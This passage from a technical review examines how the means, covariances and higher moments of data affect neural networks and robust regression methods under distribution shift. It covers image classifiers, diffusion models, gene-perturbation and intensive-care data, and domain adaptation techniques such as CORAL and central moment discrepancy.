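Belrose and colleagues wanted test images that kept certain moments of each class but were otherwise as random as possible, as measured by entropy. The normal distribution has the highest entropy for a given mean and covariance. Since real pixels have a minimum and a maximum brightness, the researchers also made a version that respects those limits, and another that matches the third moments as well. For a simpler set, they drew each pixel independently from its own distribution, which preserves the average picture but almost none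 of the relations between pixels.

Their largest images had 12,288 pixel values each, so a full table of third-order products would take up nearly eight terabytes. They matched the third moments using slices of the table instead, which still took 36 hours of computing time. Matching the means and covariances of the same collection took about a minute.

The experiments used five image collections and several modern image classifiers, most of them trained for 65,536 steps. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the matched images rose early in training and fell later. It peaked sooner and at a lower level for images with independent pixels than for images with the right covariances. Early on, some networks classified the independent-pixel images of some collections more accurately than real images they hadn't seen. By the end of training, accuracy on matched images had often fallen below the 10% expected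 from guessing. Network size made little difference.

By the time a network had learned to recognise real images, it had lost most or all of its earlier ability to classify images with the same class means and covariances but different higher moments. This is strong evidence that changing the higher moments can ruin an ordinary network's predictions.

The loss in accuracy varied by dataset. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy fell only slightly on matched images. The matched digits are still easy to recognise because the means and covariances capture most of what distinguishes a 3 from a 7. The matched CIFAR-10 images, by contrast, look nothing like frogs or trucks. For photographs of house numbers, no network ever did better than guessing on the independent-pixel images, probably because colours and fonts vary too much for an average picture to be useful.

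Belrose and colleagues motivate this learning order with a Taylor series. If the loss $L$ is a smooth enough function of a single input with mean $\mu$, its expected value is

$$E[L(X)] = L(\mu) + \frac{L''(\mu)}{2}\,E[(X-\mu)^2] + \frac{L'''(\mu)}{6}\,E[(X-\mu)^3] + \cdots$$

For a linear model of a linear mechanism under squared error, the series stops after the second-order term, but for a neural network it generally continues. Belrose and colleagues argue that the later terms start out small, because they are divided by rapidly growing factorials, and become important as training changes the network's derivatives. This is a plausibility argument, not a proof. It also doesn't apply directly to functions with corners, such as the clipped model or a network of rectified linear units, although smooth functions can approximate these closely.

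### Giving one class the moments of another

Belrose and colleagues also changed the means and covariances while altering each image as little as possible. To give pictures of aeroplanes the mean and covariance of pictures of trucks, for example, they applied the map

$$T(x) = A(x - \mu_P) + \mu_Q, \qquad A = \Sigma_P^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_P^{1/2}\,\Sigma_Q\,\Sigma_P^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\,\Sigma_P^{-1/2},$$

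where $P$ stands for the aeroplanes and $Q$ for the trucks. For a single variable, this just shifts the mean and rescales the standard deviation. No other way of reaching the new mean and covariance moves the images by a smaller mean squared distance, and that distance equals Gelbrich's bound.

After 1,024 training steps, one network assigned more than 40% of edited images to the class whose moments they had received. Every network tested did so for well over 10% of edited images at some point. A network unaffected by the edit would almost never classify an edited aeroplane as a truck. The edit's effect weakened later in training, as the networks came to rely more on other features.

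A guarantee that limits only means and covariances covers much of what affects a partly trained network, but less of what affects a fully trained one. Stopping training early would reduce the network's dependence on higher moments, but it would also remove most of the accuracy the network gains from them.

### Word pairs as covariances

The same idea applies to text. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. Belrose and colleagues first describe a text by a long list of zeros and ones, with one entry for each pair of position and token. The entry for "York" in second position is 1 if the second token is "York" and 0 otherwise.

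Each entry is zero or one, so its average is the frequency of a token at one position. A second moment, the average of the product of two entries, is the frequency with which two tokens appear at two given positions. Higher moments are the frequencies of larger groups of tokens, known as n-grams. Since embeddings are linear functions of these entries, two sources of text with the same n-gram frequencies up to order $k$ also have the same embedding moments up to order $k$.

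They tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, whose saved copies from many stages of training are public. The artificial texts preserved the frequencies of either single tokens or adjacent pairs of tokens in the training data. The models' loss on these texts fell until somewhere between step 64 and step 256, then rose until about step 1,024, which resembles the results for images. But the loss then fell again, especially in the larger models.

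Belrose and colleagues think the larger models had learned to infer the pattern of an artificial text from its earlier part. Late in training, the largest model's predictions improved from the beginning to the end of each text, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. If they are right, a model that can adapt to its input may recover from some shifts in higher moments without retraining.

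The theorem covers pairs at any distance, such as "the" and "dog" with any word in between, but Belrose and colleagues matched only adjacent pairs in these tests to keep the computation manageable. Many covariances between more distant embeddings therefore changed as well, and those changes may have caused some of the rise in loss.

Later reviews treat the learning order as well supported. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) repeats the result for language models, but adds that the strongest evidence on how data shape a model would come from controlled changes to the training data, which are expensive at realistic scale. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) raises the possibility that networks simply learn frequent patterns first, and that in natural data these may happen to be the ones that low-order statistics describe.

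### How long a higher-order signal takes to learn

Bardone and Goldt's experiment helps to separate these explanations, because in their artificial data every signal is present in every example of a class. The network has to distinguish two classes with $d$ inputs each. In the first class, all inputs are independent standard normal variables. Examples of the second class have the form

$$x = \beta_m m + \sqrt{\beta_u}\,\lambda u + S\big(\sqrt{\beta_v}\,\nu v + z\big),$$

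where $m$, $u$ and $v$ are fixed directions, $z$ is standard normal noise, $\lambda$ is standard normal, and $\nu$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The second class therefore has a different mean along $m$ and a larger variance along $u$. The matrix $S$ shrinks the data along $v$ until their variance is 1 again. With $\beta_v = 10$, as in their simulations, the values along $v$ form two narrow peaks near −0.95 and 0.95. Their mean is 0 and their variance is 1, as in the first class, but their kurtosis is about 1.35 instead of 3. If $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are independent, only higher cumulants reveal this direction.

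A network with 128 inputs and one layer of 512 hidden units learned the difference in means first, then the difference in variance, and finally the two peaks, with long periods of no progress in between. Its error on the real test data began to differ from its error on normally distributed data with the same mean and covariance only after more than a million steps. Whenever the network started to use a new signal, including the two peaks, its error rose on test data that lacked that signal.

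Bardone and Goldt also prove how many examples a single neuron needs when it sees each example once. The last column gives the values of the formulas at $d = 128$, ignoring constant factors.

| Where the signal is | Examples needed, roughly | At $d = 128$ |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance only | $d\log^2 d$ | 3,000 |
| Higher cumulants only | At least $d^3$ | 2.1 million |
| Both, with $\lambda$ and $\nu$ positively correlated | $d\log^2 d$ for each | 3,000 |

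The last row helps explain why networks learn the higher-order structure of real images so quickly. If $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are correlated, the covariance contains some information about the direction $v$, which the network can use to find the two peaks. When Bardone and Goldt set $\nu$ equal to the sign of $\lambda$, errors on the actual data and on the matched normal data diverged after about 10,000 steps. The proof for the single neuron also requires suitable starting weights, which occur in about half of random starts.

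A similar network trained on CIFAR-10 moved smoothly and quickly from learning low-order structure to learning higher-order structure. So it isn't safe to assume that higher moments are too hard for an ordinary network to learn.

### Diffusion models

The newest of the four studies, *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (Bardone, Merger and Goldt, 2026), has the closest link to squared error. A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it bit by bit. To train one, researchers add noise to real images and teach a network to predict that noise, with squared error as the loss. Bardone, Merger and Goldt did this with greyscale CIFAR-10 images. They tested the network on noisy real images and on noisy samples from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real images.

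For about the first 1,000 steps, the loss was the same on the real images and the normal samples. After that, it was lower on the real images. The quadratic identity helps explain this. The added noise is independent of the image, so the noisy image and the noise have the same joint means and covariances in both tests, and any linear noise predictor has the same loss in both. We would therefore expect equal losses while the network is still nearly linear. A nonlinear predictor can beat the best linear one on the real images, but not on the normal samples.

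The harm here is milder than in the image classifiers, which collapsed. With further training, the loss on simpler clones levelled off while the loss on real images kept falling. Switching from real images to the normal clone would raise the trained network's loss, but largely because the network would lose an advantage that only real images offer. Bardone and colleagues found the same order of learning with 100,000 photographs of faces, though the curves were noisier.

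They also prove that a simplified noise predictor with a single neuron needs a number of examples nearly proportional to $d$ to learn from the covariance, but at least on the order of $d^3$ to learn from the fourth cumulant alone. As with classification, correlated signals remove most of this gap. They caution that the theory isn't meant to predict the exact timing in large networks, which differ from the single neuron in design and training.

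### From clones to two-moment robustness

Replacing real images with a normal clone is an extreme shift. Batterman and Woodward (2025) argue in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* that image classifiers succeed because natural images have a particular structure. Brightness tends to change slowly within an object and sharply at its edges, and describing this requires correlations among more than two pixels. A normal clone destroys these edges, but a new camera or hospital scanner usually leaves them in place. The large losses of accuracy are therefore weak evidence of how much harm an everyday shift would do, or of how often such shifts leave the means and covariances unchanged.

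The four studies also used ordinary training, which rewards a network for using any feature that helps on the training data. Training for two-moment robustness could make a network more sensitive to higher moments if the means and variances of the simple features differ between environments, since the method would then favour other features, including ones that depend on higher moments. It could also make the network less sensitive if the method penalises curvature, as nonlinear DRIG did in the quadratic example.

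CIRRL's chi-squared simulation comes closer to the required test because CIRRL trains for this kind of robustness, but its normal and skewed shifts don't seem to have the same second moments. A direct test would be to train a nonlinear model with DRIG or CIRRL on several environments, then apply it to two test sets with the same joint means and covariances of inputs and outcome. One set would have normal interventions and the other skewed or heavy-tailed ones. Running an ordinary network on the same two sets would show whether robust training had increased or reduced the harm.

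## Tests on real data whose distribution shifted

Tests on real data can show whether a robust method works in practice, but all the moments tend to change together, so it is harder to tell which ones caused the result.

### Gene-perturbation data

Replogle and colleagues (2022) measured gene activity in millions of human cells after using CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, to disturb particular genes. From these data, Shen and colleagues took the ten most active genes in one type of cell and predicted the activity of one of them from the other nine. They trained on 11,485 untreated cells and on ten environments, each containing 100 to 500 cells with an intervention on one of the ten genes. They tested on hundreds of environments with interventions on other genes. The main comparison uses the 50 test environments in which least squares fitted to the untreated cells did worst.

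DRIG had the lowest worst-case error across the 50 environments, anchor regression came second, and group DRO did worse than both. Raising $\gamma$ reduced DRIG's errors in both the milder and the worst environments, but raising it above about 5 made little further difference. Because DRIG outperformed anchor regression, Shen and colleagues conclude that the interventions changed variances as well as means.

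Choosing environments where least squares fails makes every alternative look good, but it gives DRIG no obvious advantage over anchor regression. Results in individual environments were more mixed. As $\gamma$ rose, DRIG's error fell steadily in some environments, fell and then rose in others, and rose from the start in a third group, which was probably close to the untreated cells.

These results can't show any direct effect of higher moments. All the models are linear, so the quadratic identity applies to the test cells themselves. Replacing the cells in every test environment with artificial normal data with exactly the same means and covariances would not change any error in the comparison.

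Higher moments could still have had an indirect effect. If one gene's effect on another is nonlinear, a change in the shape of the first gene's distribution also changes the covariance between them, as happened with the cubic gas tariff. We can't tell from the models' errors alone whether the covariance changed for this reason or another.

Kostin and colleagues used data from the same source to test models on shifts that included some directions not seen in training. They predicted each of 28 genes from the three genes most correlated with it, and trained on untreated cells and cells from an intervention on one of those three. The test sets mixed cells from that intervention with cells from an intervention on another of the three. When all the test cells came from the intervention seen in training, anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors. Once the test sets included the new intervention,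 both did worse than least squares, and their errors grew quickly as the shift grew stronger. The errors of the method that minimises the worst-case robust risk stayed fairly stable.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Shen and colleagues trained on interventions on all ten genes, which probably covered most of the directions in which the test environments differed, while Kostin and colleagues trained on interventions on only one gene. DRIG's failures in the second study aren't evidence that skewness or tails cause harm, because that study also used linear models.

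Sola and colleagues used the same ten genes and training data to test CIRRL, which applies DRIG to features learned by an autoencoder. They compared it with the same two kinds of neural network as in the chi-squared simulation. CIRRL generally had lower errors than these networks, particularly with a large $\gamma$, and its performance levelled off once $\gamma$ exceeded 10.

Because CIRRL's features are nonlinear, the skewness and tails of the gene measurements could affect its errors. The comparison doesn't include linear DRIG or anchor regression, so it doesn't show whether the learned features were better than the raw measurements. It also doesn't show why CIRRL did better than the two networks. CIRRL's predictions may be less sensitive to the shape of the data, or it may handle large changes in means and covariances better.

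Comparing CIRRL at different values of $\gamma$ is more informative because the features stay the same, so any gain from raising $\gamma$ comes from protecting against larger second moments of those features.

### Intensive-care data

The second test by Shen and colleagues is the heart-rate example from the start of the report. They trained on 784 patients from the four regions and tested on 67 patients from Boston. The task is to predict a patient's average heart rate between 48 and 72 hours after admission from 17 variables, such as age, weight and blood test results, plus 14 markers for missing values. They replaced the missing values with zeros.

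Filling gaps this way is one reason moments change together in real data. Suppose potassium readings average 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the share of missing readings rises from 2% to 8% while the patients' actual potassium levels stay the same. With zeros in the gaps, the mean falls from 3.92 to 3.68, the standard deviation rises from 0.75 to 1.19, and the skewness goes from −2.7 to −2.2.

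DRIG had a lower mean squared error on the Boston patients than anchor regression or group DRO, neither of which improved on least squares fitted to the pooled data. DRIG also did best on the patients with the largest errors. None of the four regions met the condition for a reference environment, so the result suggests that DRIG can be useful even when its main theorem doesn't apply.

With only 67 patients, the standard error of each method's mean squared error is about 17% of its value if the errors are normal and 27% if they are Laplace, by the earlier formula for the variance of a measured loss. A comparison between two methods is more precise, because both make similar errors on the same patients. If typical errors are 12 beats per minute and the two methods' predictions typically differ by 2, the standard error of the difference in mean squared error is about 4% of the mean squared error,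 so a gain of less than about 8% could easily be due to chance. The ranking on the worst-predicted patients is even less reliable, because the largest error comes from a single person.

Testing DRIG on more patients from Boston would show more precisely how it performs there, but not how it would perform in another hospital.

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study that tests anchor regression, but not DRIG. The researchers combined nine databases from three continents, with about 400,000 patients. One task was to predict the logarithm of creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, 24 hours ahead. They used linear anchor regression and a new version, anchor boosting, which applies the same penalty to a sum of many small decision trees. They tested on each of six main databases after training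 on the other five. They used three more unusual databases, including one from a children's hospital in China, only for testing.

Both methods produced small gains. Anchor boosting reduced the mean squared error by about 1% in four of the nine databases and by about 3% in the children's hospital. Linear anchor regression reduced it by 1% to 3% in three databases, including the children's hospital. A study would need about 1,100 test patients to detect a 2% gain if its errors were like those in the invented heart-rate example above.

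Small percentage improvements can still be useful. Londschien and colleagues also asked how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model of its own. In several databases, the best anchor penalty roughly doubled that number. But for the children's hospital, a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients did as well as one trained on all the outside data.

These are the gains at the best $\gamma$ for each database, which an analyst wouldn't know in advance. When Londschien and colleagues chose $\gamma$ by leaving out one training database at a time, they usually got a value between 1 and 4, which was too low for the most unusual hospitals. For linear models, making the ordinary penalty on the slopes ten times as strong reduced the best $\gamma$ to about a tenth of its value. Comparing robust methods at one fixed $\gamma$ can therefore be misleading.

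The errors differed much more between hospitals than between methods. This contradicts anchor regression's assumption that the amount of unpredictable variation is the same everywhere. Some hospitals have patients who are harder to predict, so a higher loss there doesn't mean another model would do better.

The study doesn't separate higher moments from the first two, which would be difficult because its inputs include the highest and lowest values of each vital sign over the preceding hours. If blood pressure starts to spike higher, the average of the "highest value" input goes up. So a change in the tails of the raw measurements becomes a change in the mean of an input, which is the kind of shift that anchor regression handles.

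### Matching the features of a neural network

The methods so far prepare a model for shifts that it hasn't seen. If unlabelled data from the new environment are available, an analyst can instead train a network whose features have similar distributions in both environments. This is unsupervised domain adaptation. The network minimises

$$E[\ell(\text{training data})] + \lambda\,d(H_S, H_T),$$

where $H_S$ and $H_T$ are the outputs of a hidden layer on the training (source) and new (target) data, $d$ is a measure of their difference, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

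CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares covariances. For a layer with $m$ units, the deep version that Sun and Saenko introduced in 2016 uses the penalty

$$d = \frac{1}{4m^2}\,\|C_S - C_T\|_F^2,$$

where $C_S$ and $C_T$ are the covariance matrices of the units and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ adds up the squares of all the entries.

Zellinger, Lughofer and colleagues (2017), in *Central Moment Discrepancy (CMD) for Domain-Invariant Representation Learning*, go beyond second moments. For units whose outputs lie between $a$ and $b$, their penalty is

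$$d = \frac{\|\bar{H}_S - \bar{H}_T\|}{b - a} + \sum_{k=2}^{K}\frac{\|c_k(H_S) - c_k(H_T)\|}{(b - a)^k},$$

where $\bar{H}$ lists the means of the units and $c_k$ lists the averages of the $k$th powers of their deviations from those means. The analyst chooses the highest order, $K$. With $K = 2$ the penalty compares only means and variances.

The penalty treats each unit separately. If two units rise and fall together in the source data but move in opposite directions in the target data, the penalty can still be zero for every $K$. CORAL would detect this difference, though it ignores the means. Comparing the two methods therefore does not test matching two moments against matching many.

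Higher-order moment matching, a later method, does include relations between units, by comparing averages of products of three or four units. A layer of 100 units has a million products of three units if different orderings count separately, so in practice the method compares groups of units or a random selection of products.

Zellinger and colleagues tested their penalty, central moment discrepancy, on two datasets. The first contains Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. A network learns to recognise favourable reviews in one category and is tested on another. The second, Office, contains pictures of objects in 31 classes, taken from Amazon's website, a webcam and a digital camera. On the reviews, networks trained with central moment discrepancy were more accurate than networks trained with MMD and two other methods of the time. On Office, they achieved the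 highest accuracy reported until then for most of the six pairs of source and target.

They also found that matching means alone was less accurate than matching several moments. This suggests that other moments mattered, but those could have been just the variances. Varying $K$ in an otherwise identical network is a better test. Accuracy was stable over a range of $K$, which gives no sign that any particular higher moment was crucial.

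This isn't strong evidence that higher moments are harmless, because the penalty gives them little weight. Suppose a unit's output is 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability in the source data. In the target data, it is 0.5 with probability 3/4, and 0.1 or 0.9 with probability 1/8 each. The mean, variance and skewness are the same, but the kurtosis rises from 1 to 4. With $K = 4$, the penalty is only 0.0048, the same as for a shift of 0.0048 in the mean alone.

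A gain from matching more moments is also hard to interpret because the penalty changes which features the network learns. It may learn features that happen to work better in the new environment, even if the higher moments of the old features did no harm.

The records set in 2017 are now mainly of historical interest. Londschien and colleagues note that large comparisons since then have often found methods for handling unseen environments no better than simple baselines. Those comparisons cover a harder problem, in which the network sees no data from the new environment, but they still give reason for caution about successes on one or two benchmark collections.

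### Adjusting features without retraining

Many networks contain batch normalisation, a step that subtracts a unit's mean and divides by its standard deviation. After training, the network normally keeps using the means and variances of the training data. An analyst can replace them with those of the new data without labels or retraining. This corrects for a change, such as a camera that makes every picture darker, if the change only shifts and rescales each unit's output.

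The adjustment does not change the shape of each unit's distribution. Suppose the next step in the network responds only to values more than two standard deviations above the mean. It responds to 2.3% of inputs if the unit's output is normal, but to 5% if the output becomes exponential, even after the analyst has corrected the mean and variance.

Exact feature distribution matching, which researchers developed for giving one picture the style of another and for training more robust classifiers, also changes the shape of a unit's distribution. It replaces each of the unit's values in the first set with the value of the same rank in the second. For example, suppose the first set is 1, 2 and 6 and the second is 10, 14 and 15. Matching only the mean and standard deviation turns the first set into 11, 12 and 16, while exact matching turns it into 10, 14 and 15. Both results have a mean of 13 and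 the same variance, but they are skewed in opposite directions.

The table compares the five methods.

| Method | What it matches | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL | Covariances between units | Means and higher moments |
| Central moment discrepancy | Each unit's mean and its central moments up to order $K$ | Covariances between units, moments above order $K$ |
| Higher-order moment matching | Average products of a chosen number of units | Moments of other orders |
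| Replacing batch-normalisation statistics | Each unit's mean and variance | Covariances between units, higher moments |
| Exact feature distribution matching | Each unit's whole distribution | Relations between units |

### When matching the inputs makes predictions worse

All five methods work without labels from the new environment, so they can't detect a change in what the features mean. For example, "predictable" is a complaint in a review of a thriller but may be praise in a review of an oven. Matching the word's frequency across the two categories wouldn't correct a model trained only on thriller reviews.

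Theories of matching usually assume that this problem does not occur. *Moment-Based Domain Adaptation* (2020), for instance, assumes covariate shift, in which the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Besides changes in how the inputs were selected, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) list two other kinds of shift in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*: a change in a misleading correlation that the model had relied on, and label shift, which is a change in how common each label is.

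Under label shift, matching more of the distribution can reduce accuracy more. Suppose a unit's output is close to 1 for sick patients and close to −1 for healthy ones, and the model classifies a patient as sick if the output is above 0. Half the training patients were sick, but only 10% of patients at a new hospital are. Without any matching, the model makes no errors there.

Correcting the mean and variance does no harm here, because it only moves the boundary from 0 to −0.8, which still separates the two groups. Exact matching forces half the outputs close to 1, as in training. The model then calls half the patients sick, and 40% of all patients are healthy but diagnosed as sick. The higher moments of the output did change between the two hospitals, but trying to undo that change caused all the errors.

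### Measuring the part due to higher moments

None of the studies in this section measured how much of a natural shift's harm came from higher moments. In principle, an analyst with outcomes from the new environment could do so. The first step is to shift, stretch and rotate the training data until inputs and outcome have the same joint means and covariances as the new data, with the kind of map that Belrose and colleagues used on images. If $P$ is the training distribution, $Q$ the new one and $P'$ the adjusted version of $P$, the change in a model's expected loss $L$ splits into two parts:

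$$L(Q) - L(P) = \big[L(P') - L(P)\big] + \big[L(Q) - L(P')\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of the means and covariances, and the second is the effect of everything else. For a linear model under squared error, the second bracket is always zero.

The split depends on which change the analyst makes first, however. In the earlier clipped model, with cutoffs at −3 and 3 and $Y = X$, the expected loss rises from almost 0 to 0.48 when $X$ changes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 to a Laplace distribution with standard deviation 2. If the analyst doubles the standard deviation first, the loss rises to 0.18, so the change of shape seems to account for the remaining 0.30. If the analyst changes the shape first, the shape adds only 0.01 and the standard deviation adds 0.47.

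Both calculations are correct. Fat tails harm this model little when the data are narrow but a lot when the data are wide, so part of the harm comes from the two together. An analyst who reported only one order of calculation could attribute most of the harm to higher moments, or almost none of it.

Adjusting the training data may produce impossible values, such as a negative blood pressure or a 0.7 for sex when it is coded as 0 or 1, and a nonlinear model's predictions on such data mean little. Also, 67 patients are too few to estimate the covariances of 31 inputs and an outcome well enough to match them reliably.
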